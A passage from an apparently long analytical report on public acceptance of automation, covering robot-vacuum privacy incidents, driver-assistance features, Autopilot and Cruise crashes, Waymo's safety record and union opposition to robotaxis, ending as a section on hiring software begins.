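One participant in the Swiss study, a 71-year-old woman, talked to her Roomba and felt bad about letting it work alone. Before a holiday, she phoned the researchers to ask whether a neighbour should take it so it wouldn't lack attention. She stopped using it after about three months but still wanted to keep it.

People can therefore accept a technology without continuing to use it. A household that leaves its robot vacuum in a cupboard has no reason to campaign against robot vacuums. Even if most buyers did the same, the technology could still become normal, because their disappointment would remain private. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave have less reason to stay and complain. An unhappy owner can switch the robot off, while a shopper who dislikes self-checkout has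 to persuade the store to change or find another store.

Paid cleaners are the most likely to have a grievance about work lost to robot vacuums. Four of the nine Swiss households employed a cleaner, as did seven of the 30 in Atlanta. Neither study describes a household that dismissed its cleaner, and the robots did only part of the job. The Swiss households, for example, hardly ever used them in the bathroom because they feared water would damage the robots. Cleaners' lack of protest is weak evidence that none lost work, because they usually work alone and seldom have a union, so some could have lost hours without anyone noticing.

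### How the robots acquired cameras

The Roombas in these studies had no cameras and no internet connection. Some of the Swiss participants still felt that a machine moving around by itself intruded on their privacy, and they disliked running it while they were out. iRobot's first camera-guided Roomba went on sale in 2015, 13 years after the original. The camera picks out landmarks so the robot can map the home and clean it in orderly rows. Many households had therefore got used to robot vacuums before the machines could record them, so their acceptance of the early models can't count as consent to the later ones.

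The first large dispute began in July 2017, when iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, told Reuters that the company might agree to share its maps of customers' homes with Amazon, Apple or Google. The story originally said that iRobot might sell the maps, and other outlets repeated this. Reuters later corrected the story to say that iRobot might share them for free with customers' consent, and Angle promised never to sell customers' data.

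In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contractors in Venezuela had posted 15 images from inside people's homes to private groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. Test versions of a Roomba had taken the pictures in 2020, and iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, whose contractors label images to train software. iRobot said that it had never sold these test models to the public and that the testers had signed agreements to share video. Several testers later told the magazine that they hadn't realised people would look at the images. iRobot had sent Scale AI more than two million images in total, and the same contractors could have leaked others without anyone finding out.

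In 2024, intruders took control of customers' Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. Australia's ABC News reported that a Minnesota lawyer's robot shouted racial slurs at his family and another chased a dog in Los Angeles. Journalists confirmed only a few cases, and the total remains unknown. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other websites, but security researchers had already shown that an intruder could bypass the PIN meant to protect the video feed.

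The DJI Romo flaw exposed far more homes, apparently without anyone exploiting it. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Azdoufal could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of the homes. He reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge.

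TechSpot gives a higher count, more than 10,000 DJI devices. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, and it installed fixes automatically on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal then found further weaknesses, including one so serious that The Verge withheld the details.

### A new owner for iRobot and a ban on new foreign models

iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its value had fallen from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million, although it still had 42 percent of the US market, according to Fortune (2025). This was a commercial failure, and there is little sign that customers were punishing the company over privacy. It had faced cheaper rivals, and Amazon had dropped a plan to buy it after the European Union signalled an objection, WBUR (2025) reports. The EU's concern was competition between sellers.

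The buyer was Picea, the Chinese company that already made most of iRobot's vacuums. When the sale closed in January 2026, iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect US customers' data. It has a board of US citizens and its own data security officer. These safeguards may work well, but owners of older Roombas had no say in the sale. Those who gave a map of their home to an American-owned company now rely on a legal separation to keep it from a Chinese parent company.

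On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises wireless devices for sale, added "advanced robotic devices" produced abroad to its list of equipment that poses a security risk. New models on this list can't get the authorisation they need, according to the law firm Steptoe. The announcement emphasised walking robots, but the FCC clarified that it also covered vacuums, according to Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*. The definition includes ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have a fairly modest data connection, Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports.

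The FCC argued that foreign entities could use the robots' sensors to collect sensitive data and could also disrupt supplies, according to *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026). The FCC called the rule "country neutral", though Deseret News (2026) notes that the five largest makers of cleaning robots are all Chinese. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the rule depends on where a robot is made, regardless of the maker's nationality. Future Roombas from Picea's factories in China and Vietnam would therefore presumably need special approval too.

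Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised. Vacuum Wars' *Will Your Robot Vacuum Still Work* adds that makers may issue basic software updates until at least the start of 2029. If the FCC didn't extend that date, the rule could leave older robots less secure, because makers couldn't fix newly discovered flaws. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the Romo incident, because DJI didn't sell the Romo in the United States and the fault was in how its servers checked permissions, which an American manufacturer could also get wrong.

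The ban is very costly for manufacturers, but it is a poor example of public backlash. It came from national security officials who objected to where the robots were made. There is no evidence that owners campaigned for it, and the rule would allow a similar robot from an American factory.

### Why scandal rarely led to refusal

The simplest explanation is that owners don't know about the privacy risks. They can't see a stranger using a robot's camera the way they can see a robot stuck under the sofa. Romo owners didn't need to install the repair, so many may never have heard of the flaw. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of internet-connected devices' poor security that "we already knew that", and a reader replied that what matters is how many other people don't know. The Ecovacs case supports this explanation a little, because the Minnesota lawyer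 put his robot in the garage and stopped using it once he had heard it shouting.

But the map dispute and the toilet photograph made international news, and no sizeable boycott seems to have followed. Some people probably knew about the risk and decided that cleaner floors were worth it. The average risk may well be small. Picea alone says it has made more than 20 million robot vacuums, and 7,000 is about one for every 2,900 of those. That average greatly understates the risk to Romo owners, though, and ignores flaws that nobody has reported. A bank can also refund a false withdrawal, but DJI couldn't have undone a stranger watching a child get dressed, and it's hard to put a price on that.

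Exchanging data for a clean floor is a fair bargain only if people know what data the company takes, and much of that data may not be necessary. When iRobot was close to bankruptcy, The Verge reported that a Roomba should still clean without its app or the company's servers. Its owner would lose scheduling and other features, but basic cleaning doesn't require sending a map of the home to anyone.

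In a 2019 paper, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offered a third explanation, digital resignation, which means wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They argue that companies encourage it, for instance by writing privacy policies in vague or technical language. In an earlier survey of 1,506 American adults, Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy found that 58 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

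Resignation explains why people accept phones and search engines better than it explains why they accept robot vacuums. It is hard to work or bank without going online, but anyone can clean a floor with an ordinary vacuum. Resignation can explain why owners leave a robot vacuum connected, especially if they paid about $2,000 for a Romo, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they bought one.

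An experiment could help separate the three explanations for owners' inaction. Researchers could tell some owners exactly what their robot sends and to whom, and give others the same information and a simple switch that stops the data without affecting the cleaning. If ignorance is the main reason for inaction, the information alone should lead many people to unplug the robot or search its settings. Resigned owners would do little unless they had the switch, and owners who thought the bargain was fair would mostly leave the switch alone. No published study of robot vacuum owners seems to have done this. Ignorance probably explains the most, since people need to know about a risk before they can weigh it or resign themselves to it.

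### Which uses of home data people object to

People seldom object to every use of their data. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness but would object if the doctor told the patient's employer.

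A robot vacuum needs a picture of the living room to avoid the table, and few owners would object to that. The same picture causes outrage when it appears in a contractor's social media group, because the recipient and the terms have changed. Angle's remarks in 2017 caused a dispute because the maps might go to companies that could use them to sell things. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults to rate thousands of hypothetical flows of smart-home data. People found flows more acceptable if the device's owner had consented, and less acceptable if the purpose was advertising. The survey measured opinions, and people may behave differently when they have to click "agree" on a real device.

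Like robot vacuums, Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras are devices that people buy for their own homes and can switch off. In February 2026, a Super Bowl advertisement promoted a Ring feature that uses a network of home cameras to search for lost dogs. Many people saw it as a step towards wider surveillance, and Ring owners were among those who protested online. The backlash seems to have led Amazon to end a partnership with a police surveillance firm, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

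Ownership alone doesn't protect a device from backlash. Ring owners had bought cameras to watch their own doorsteps, and the advertisement suggested that the footage could serve a new purpose and go to new recipients. That gave owners something definite to oppose. The Romo flaw was arguably worse because it exposed the inside of people's homes, but DJI had no wish to defend it and released a fix within a few weeks, so owners had no policy to oppose.

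Norms can also shift as people get used to a technology. If every vacuum sends pictures to its maker, buyers may come to expect it. Under Nissenbaum's theory, norms can change, but habit alone doesn't justify a new flow of information. People still have to judge whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting, such as letting people relax unobserved at home.

### Visitors and cleaners

An owner's control over a robot vacuum does little to protect the privacy of other people in the home. A dinner guest may not know that the robot has a camera, and would probably find it awkward to ask the host to unplug it. The guest hasn't agreed to be recorded, and can't find out later where a recording went or use the owner's app to delete it.

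Cleaners can't avoid a robot vacuum's camera as easily as guests, who can leave. A cleaner may spend hours in the same rooms as the robot and may lose the job for objecting to the camera. The owner might also use the camera to check on the cleaner's work, which would be a form of workplace monitoring. iRobot told MIT Technology Review that it had relied on its paid testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the robot's surroundings, which made the testers responsible for everyone else's privacy.

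People recorded by someone else's robot vacuum are bystanders, much like pedestrians near a driverless car. Robot vacuums have caused far less public dispute than driverless cars, perhaps because they can't seriously injure bystanders and because they record people one household at a time. A cleaner who works in ten homes may pass ten cameras a week, each with a different owner and possibly a different manufacturer. The cleaner has no single company to complain to and no public meeting where they can raise the problem.

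## Driver assistance, driverless cars and risk to other people

Cars can hurt bystanders far more seriously than robot vacuums can, yet carmakers have automated parts of driving for decades with little protest. Nearly all of that automation left a human driver in charge. Organised opposition came mainly after companies began to remove the driver, so we can compare reactions to different amounts of automation in the same kind of machine.

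### Automation that drivers hardly notice

Cruise control holds a steady speed until the driver brakes. Anti-lock brakes, which spread from expensive cars in the 1970s and 1980s, release and reapply the brakes many times a second so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. Stability control, introduced in 1995, brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and slows or stops the car if the driver doesn't.

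Regulators usually waited for evidence before requiring a feature, which may explain the lack of protest. Before the United States required stability control on all new cars from the 2012 model year, researchers had found that it cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half. Automatic emergency braking has a similar history. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which it reduced front-to-rear crashes by up to half, and 20 carmakers pledged to make it standard before any US rule required it. When regulators set a stricter standard in 2024, the objection came from the industry's trade group, which sued.

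Anti-lock brakes fit this explanation less well. In 2009, US regulators estimated that the brakes had reduced crashes overall but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Most drivers had accepted them long before anyone could establish how much they improved safety, so acceptance can't have required proof of a large benefit.

Anti-lock brakes, stability control and emergency braking rarely act. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, thinks drivers leave crash avoidance features on because the features are unobtrusive in normal driving.

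People can reject a safety feature with a proven benefit if it gets in their way. In the 1974 model year, the United States required most new cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. There was already good evidence that seat belts saved many lives. But a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Drivers complained so much that in October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, Congress banned regulators from requiring the interlock.

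### Features that interrupt the driver

Lane departure warnings alert a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, and many newer systems also steer the car back. The warnings can go off several times on an ordinary trip, especially if the driver doesn't signal. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that of 983 cars brought to dealerships for servicing, only 51 percent had their lane system switched on. Drivers were more likely to leave on warnings that vibrated the seat or steering wheel (54 percent) than warnings that beeped (46 percent).

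When IIHS researchers repeated the study in 2023 with 2,384 cars, 87 percent had the system on. Most manufacturers had replaced beeps with vibration or let drivers choose between them, and the newer systems usually steered as well as warned. They were also "a little harder to turn off", according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). Just over half the cars made drivers use a settings menu, whereas all but one model in the earlier study had a button.

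The 87 percent therefore reflects some mixture of approval and inconvenience. The two samples also differed. The second covered six manufacturers, down from nine, and Cox and colleagues deliberately included extra Volvos and Mazdas. Use ranged from 56 to 99 percent between manufacturers, so a different selection of cars could have changed the average considerably. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and the two manufacturers that kept audible alerts had much lower rates than the rest.

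Sound made an even clearer difference with speeding warnings. In the same study, about 70 percent of cars with a visual warning had it turned on, compared with only 14 percent of those with an audible one. In an earlier survey, more than 60 percent of drivers had said they would be willing to keep an audible warning on. Most of them were imagining the sound, which may explain why their answers differed so much from what drivers do.

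The European Union made speed assistance compulsory on all new cars from July 2024. The system reads road signs or uses a map to find the limit, and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator when the car exceeds it. Drivers can override it or turn it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Many complained that it misread signs and beeped at them needlessly. Renault and Dacia now advertise a button that restores a driver's preferred settings in a couple of presses, which suggests that customers were unhappy with the default.

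Nevertheless, there has been no backlash as large as the one against the American interlock. Drivers who dislike the beeping can turn it off in a few seconds so, like owners of disappointing robot vacuums, they have little reason to organise. Drivers could not turn off the interlock without tampering with the car.

Drivers may also dislike being contradicted. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023), 324 people used a simulated smart home that sometimes undid what they had just done, for example by turning off a light they had switched on. These conflicts reduced acceptance, and reduced it more when the home acted more autonomously. A simulated home is very different from a real car, but the result is consistent with drivers accepting a system that helps them stop more readily than one that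 objects to how they are driving.

### When drivers trust the car too much

Tesla released Autopilot in 2015. It steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system can't handle something. Unlike emergency braking, which acts for a second or two in a crisis, Autopilot may drive for an hour without a problem. IIHS warns that such systems can give drivers a false sense of security and bore them until they stop paying attention. Drivers who like the system best may be most at risk, so acceptance can itself be a safety problem.

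In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more alerts and checks on the driver's attention. The following April, federal regulators reported that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. They also opened a new investigation into whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

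Drivers tend to get the blame for these crashes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A human takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where automation had left operators with confusing information and little time.

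A later legal case partly supports this idea. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but she was also the only person in a position to make up for several of Uber's decisions.

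A Florida jury divided the blame differently after a 2019 crash in Key Largo. On 25 April, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

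McGee settled with the victims. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s Autopilot fatality case*. Most of that, $200 million, was punitive damages, and Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, and noted that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to brake.

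In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in a joint brief that the punitive damages were excessive and that carmakers should not be liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeals court had not published a decision by late 2026.

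Tesla had won earlier jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, so one verdict doesn't establish how juries will usually divide the blame, but it does show that a driver's mistake won't always shield the manufacturer. The people harmed in the California cases had been inside the Tesla, whereas Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. That may have made it harder to persuade a jury that the careless driver alone was to blame.

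### How Cruise lost its permits

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrians who cross in front of it have not chosen to trust it. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its permits ten weeks later.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

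Cruise met regulators the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection interfered in some meetings. The firm also found that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, because employees expected regulators to see it in the video.

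The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The dragging was so serious that Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had disclosed everything, but its silence made it impossible to treat the crash as an engineering fault that the company could be trusted to fix. Cruise recalled its 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis.

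Waymo handled a later collision differently. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo said it contacted federal regulators the same day. The regulators opened an investigation, but Waymo continued to operate. The comparison is rough, because the child's injuries were minor and Waymo had a longer safety record by then. But it suggests that regulators may tolerate a crash if the company does not conceal it.

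The Washington Post reported that a hacker working for the plaintiffs in the Benavides case recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reports. Whoever holds the record of a crash has an advantage over the people hurt in it, much as British banks had an advantage over customers who disputed a withdrawal.

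### Attacks on the cars

People began attacking Waymo's cars while most still had safety drivers. By late 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, had slashed tyres, thrown rocks and in one case waved a gun at a safety driver. Activists in San Francisco discovered in 2023 that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people protesting against immigration raids burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025.

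The motives varied. The cone campaign aimed to limit robotaxis and private cars in general. The Los Angeles protesters were angry about something else, though some also saw the cars' cameras as a tool for the police. An empty car could also be a convenient target simply because nobody is inside to fight back or get hurt.

A cat's death mobilised some residents more than attacks of this kind did. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner shop in San Francisco, and neighbours built a shrine. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars can operate in their communities. Human drivers kill cats every day, but those deaths don't lead to proposals for a similar vote on human driving.

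### Cities, states and drivers' unions

Waymo had about 4,000 driverless cars by September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* that lawmakers in 25 states had introduced more than 65 bills on self-driving technology. Robotaxis made up less than 1 percent of the US market for app-based rides in 2025, so drivers were mostly opposing losses they expected in the future.

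Their unions have raised concerns about both jobs and safety, as the cashiers' union did in Long Beach. They say robotaxis reduce demand for drivers and can't cope with severe weather, road hazards or disrupted traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had failed, and the company temporarily suspended its service.

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed requiring every self-driving car to carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", who would have immediate access to the controls and earn at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a "de facto ban". The council passed the rules, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them, and a vote to override the veto failed 7–5 on 15 October, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters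 told MPR News they would try again.

Waymo had a point about the ban, since paying a driver to sit in every car would remove most of the saving that makes a robotaxi worth running. Long Beach's required ratio of staff to self-checkout machines had a similar effect at stores that closed their machines instead of hiring attendants. A human monitor would also be likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because they would have little to do for hours but could take the blame for a crash.

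San Diego's council has less power. California's state agencies issue the permits, so the council could only pass a resolution. In September 2026 it voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). On the day of the vote, transport workers and labour leaders campaigned beside two council members. Driverless taxis had recently made headlines for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

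Opponents have done best in New York, where the law already required a human driver. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 amid union opposition. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. New York's opponents only had to stop a change in the law, whereas those in Minneapolis had to pass one over a veto. This may matter as much to the outcome as the strength of public feeling.

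The campaign was still spreading in late October, when drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several groups warned a transportation committee about risks to jobs and safety (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). Unions organised and sustained the opposition, but the public already had doubts. In a University of California San Diego survey of 4,631 Americans, conducted in late 2021 when few cities had robotaxis, most expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, and more than 60 percent said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in one (HealthDay, *Most Americans say they don’t trust driverless cars*, 2026).

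### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on crashes favours Waymo much more than the politics do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compared the cars' crashes with police records for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's overall rate was significantly lower for crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

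An independent IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and includes minor crashes that police would normally record. Waymo had 64 of these, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven relatively little there.

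Waymo reports in newer figures that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

| Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | Any injury, vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87–99% |
| 56.7 million | Airbag deployed, vehicles at an intersection | 91% | 76–98% |
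| About 50 million | All crashes police would normally record | 68% | About 59–75% |
| 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85–99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are rough calculations from crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, and leaves the others as unknown. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86 percent, down from 95.

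The human benchmark is also partly an estimate. Many people never report minor injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 percent that go unreported. The true figure may differ between cities. But this correction can't account for most of an 82 percent reduction, and Waymo doesn't apply it to serious injuries or airbag deployments. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, found a pattern consistent with fewer collisions at intersections. It also cites an earlier Waymo study that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's estimate has changed little since then, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

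Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than American drivers did. Waymo's cars are only now reaching that distance, and they have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

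Bystanders seem to be among those who benefit most. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65. A pedestrian in San Francisco who never rides in a robotaxi is probably still safer when the approaching car is a Waymo than when a person is driving.

However, crash rates leave out much of what residents complain about. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything isn't counted as a crash, though the delay could kill someone. Waymo's comparison also excludes incidents in which nothing touches its car, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid it and falls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous even if no child is crossing.

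### Why a better record has not settled the dispute

In an influential 1969 analysis, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts about a thousand times more risk when it is voluntary, as in skiing, than when it is involuntary, as in living near a power station. On this view, a robotaxi's passengers could accept a risk that the pedestrians around it would not.

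Later researchers doubted Starr's figure of a thousand, because it depends heavily on how benefits are measured and which activities count as voluntary. Starr also assumed that people had accepted the risks they lived with, but they may have had no say. Pedestrians don't choose the risk from human drivers either, so imposed risk alone can't explain why robotaxis attract more opposition than ordinary cars.

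The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly each one was. Slovic's summary of this work, *Perception of Risk* (1987), grouped most of these qualities into two factors. Dread risk is high when people feel they have no control, expect deaths or a catastrophe, and think others get the benefits. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

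A driverless car is clearly high on unknown risk. It is less clearly high on dread, because a crash can't kill thousands of people, but pedestrians have no control over the car and see a distant company making money. Nordhoff found 25 sentences in the San Francisco comments about the lack of public consultation. The key words for this theme included "guinea pigs" and "without consent". Nordhoff also cites research finding that neighbours object less to wind farms if they share in the benefits and have a fair chance to take part in the decision.

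Slovic added that some accidents act as signals. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but it convinced many people that nobody had nuclear power under control, and the industry suffered for decades. The Cruise crash seems to have had a similar effect. This reaction may be rational. Cruise ran the same software in all 950 cars, so one crash revealed more about the other cars than a taxi driver dragging a pedestrian would reveal about other drivers.

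Familiarity may matter more than consent. Pedestrians fiercely opposed ordinary cars when they were new. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device on every car in the city that would limit its speed to 25 mph. Carmakers and dealers campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. Americans gradually stopped treating road deaths as an outrage, though tens of thousands of people still died each year. The GHSA, which represents state road safety offices, complained in 2026 that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

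Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan tested how high that standard is in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). Many of the 4,566 participants in their three studies would not switch to a self-driving car unless it was far safer than the average driver. The two reasons were algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better, and most people's belief that they drive better than average. If a driver believes she has half the average risk of a crash, a car that is 30 percent safer than average will seem 40 percent more dangerous than driving herself, since 0.7 is 1.4 times 0.5.

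Participants in these studies answered questions about cars they might ride in, so the results are better evidence about customers than about bystanders. A pedestrian may think she is an excellent driver, but her skill doesn't protect her from someone else's car. For her, the relevant comparison is between the driverless car and whoever would otherwise be driving. The finding of 68 percent fewer crashes should persuade her if she knows about it and believes it. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which gives her a reason to hesitate, so the IIHS study is more useful for persuading sceptics than another Waymo paper would be.

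Better safety evidence has not yet made Americans much more confident in driverless cars. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, reported by the Miami Herald, only 13 percent thought driverless cars were the safest option, down from 18 percent in 2018. Waymo's cars had driven more than a hundred million miles in the meantime, but most people have probably heard more about Cruise than about the statistical evidence on safety.

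### Riders and everyone else

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. In a UT Austin survey of 8,567 Americans, about a quarter felt comfortable riding in one alone, compared with nearly 72 percent of those who had already done so. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 71 percent of 5,119 adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 percent who would not be comfortable at all. Only 5 percent had ever ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

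Self-selection could explain the whole difference in comfort, because nobody assigned these people to ride and someone frightened of driverless cars is unlikely to order one. Suppose rides have no effect on opinion, and that 5 percent of people have ridden, 72 percent of them comfortable. Comfortable riders would then make up 3.6 percent of the population, or about one in seven of all comfortable people. Uncomfortable riders would make up 1.4 percent, or about one in 54 of all uncomfortable people. Comfortable people would therefore have to be nearly eight times as likely to try a ride, which is quite plausible for something that most Americans can easily avoid.

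Rides may well have some effect on acceptance too. Halvachi and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers were more accepting of automated driving after they first tried it. Comparing the same people before and after removes much of the problem, though the volunteers knew that a simulator couldn't hurt them.

A city could test this properly by offering free robotaxi rides by lottery and surveying winners and losers a few months later. That would mainly measure how people feel about being passengers. To learn about bystanders, researchers would need to survey people on streets that robotaxis use heavily and on similar streets that they don't, before and after the service starts. Bystanders' views matter because many of them will never order a ride but can vote for a council that wants to stop the cars.

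## Hiring software and being judged by a machine

Unlike a cash machine or robot vacuum, hiring software compares people with one another and helps to decide which of them get a job. Applicants usually can't see the software that scores them, whereas a pedestrian can at least see a driverless car coming. Hiring software met little organised opposition for about 25 years. Then, within a few years, its makers and users faced formal complaints, a lawsuit that could cover millions of applicants, and new laws in the United States and Europe.

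### From the advert to the interview

Software can affect people's chances of getting a job before they apply. An employer that advertises online can choose who sees the advert, and the platform's software narrows the audience further. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica reported that dozens of large employers had limited job adverts on Facebook to particular age groups. A 60-year-old who never saw an advert, and so never applied, had no rejection to complain about. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop employers from targeting job adverts by age, gender or postcode.

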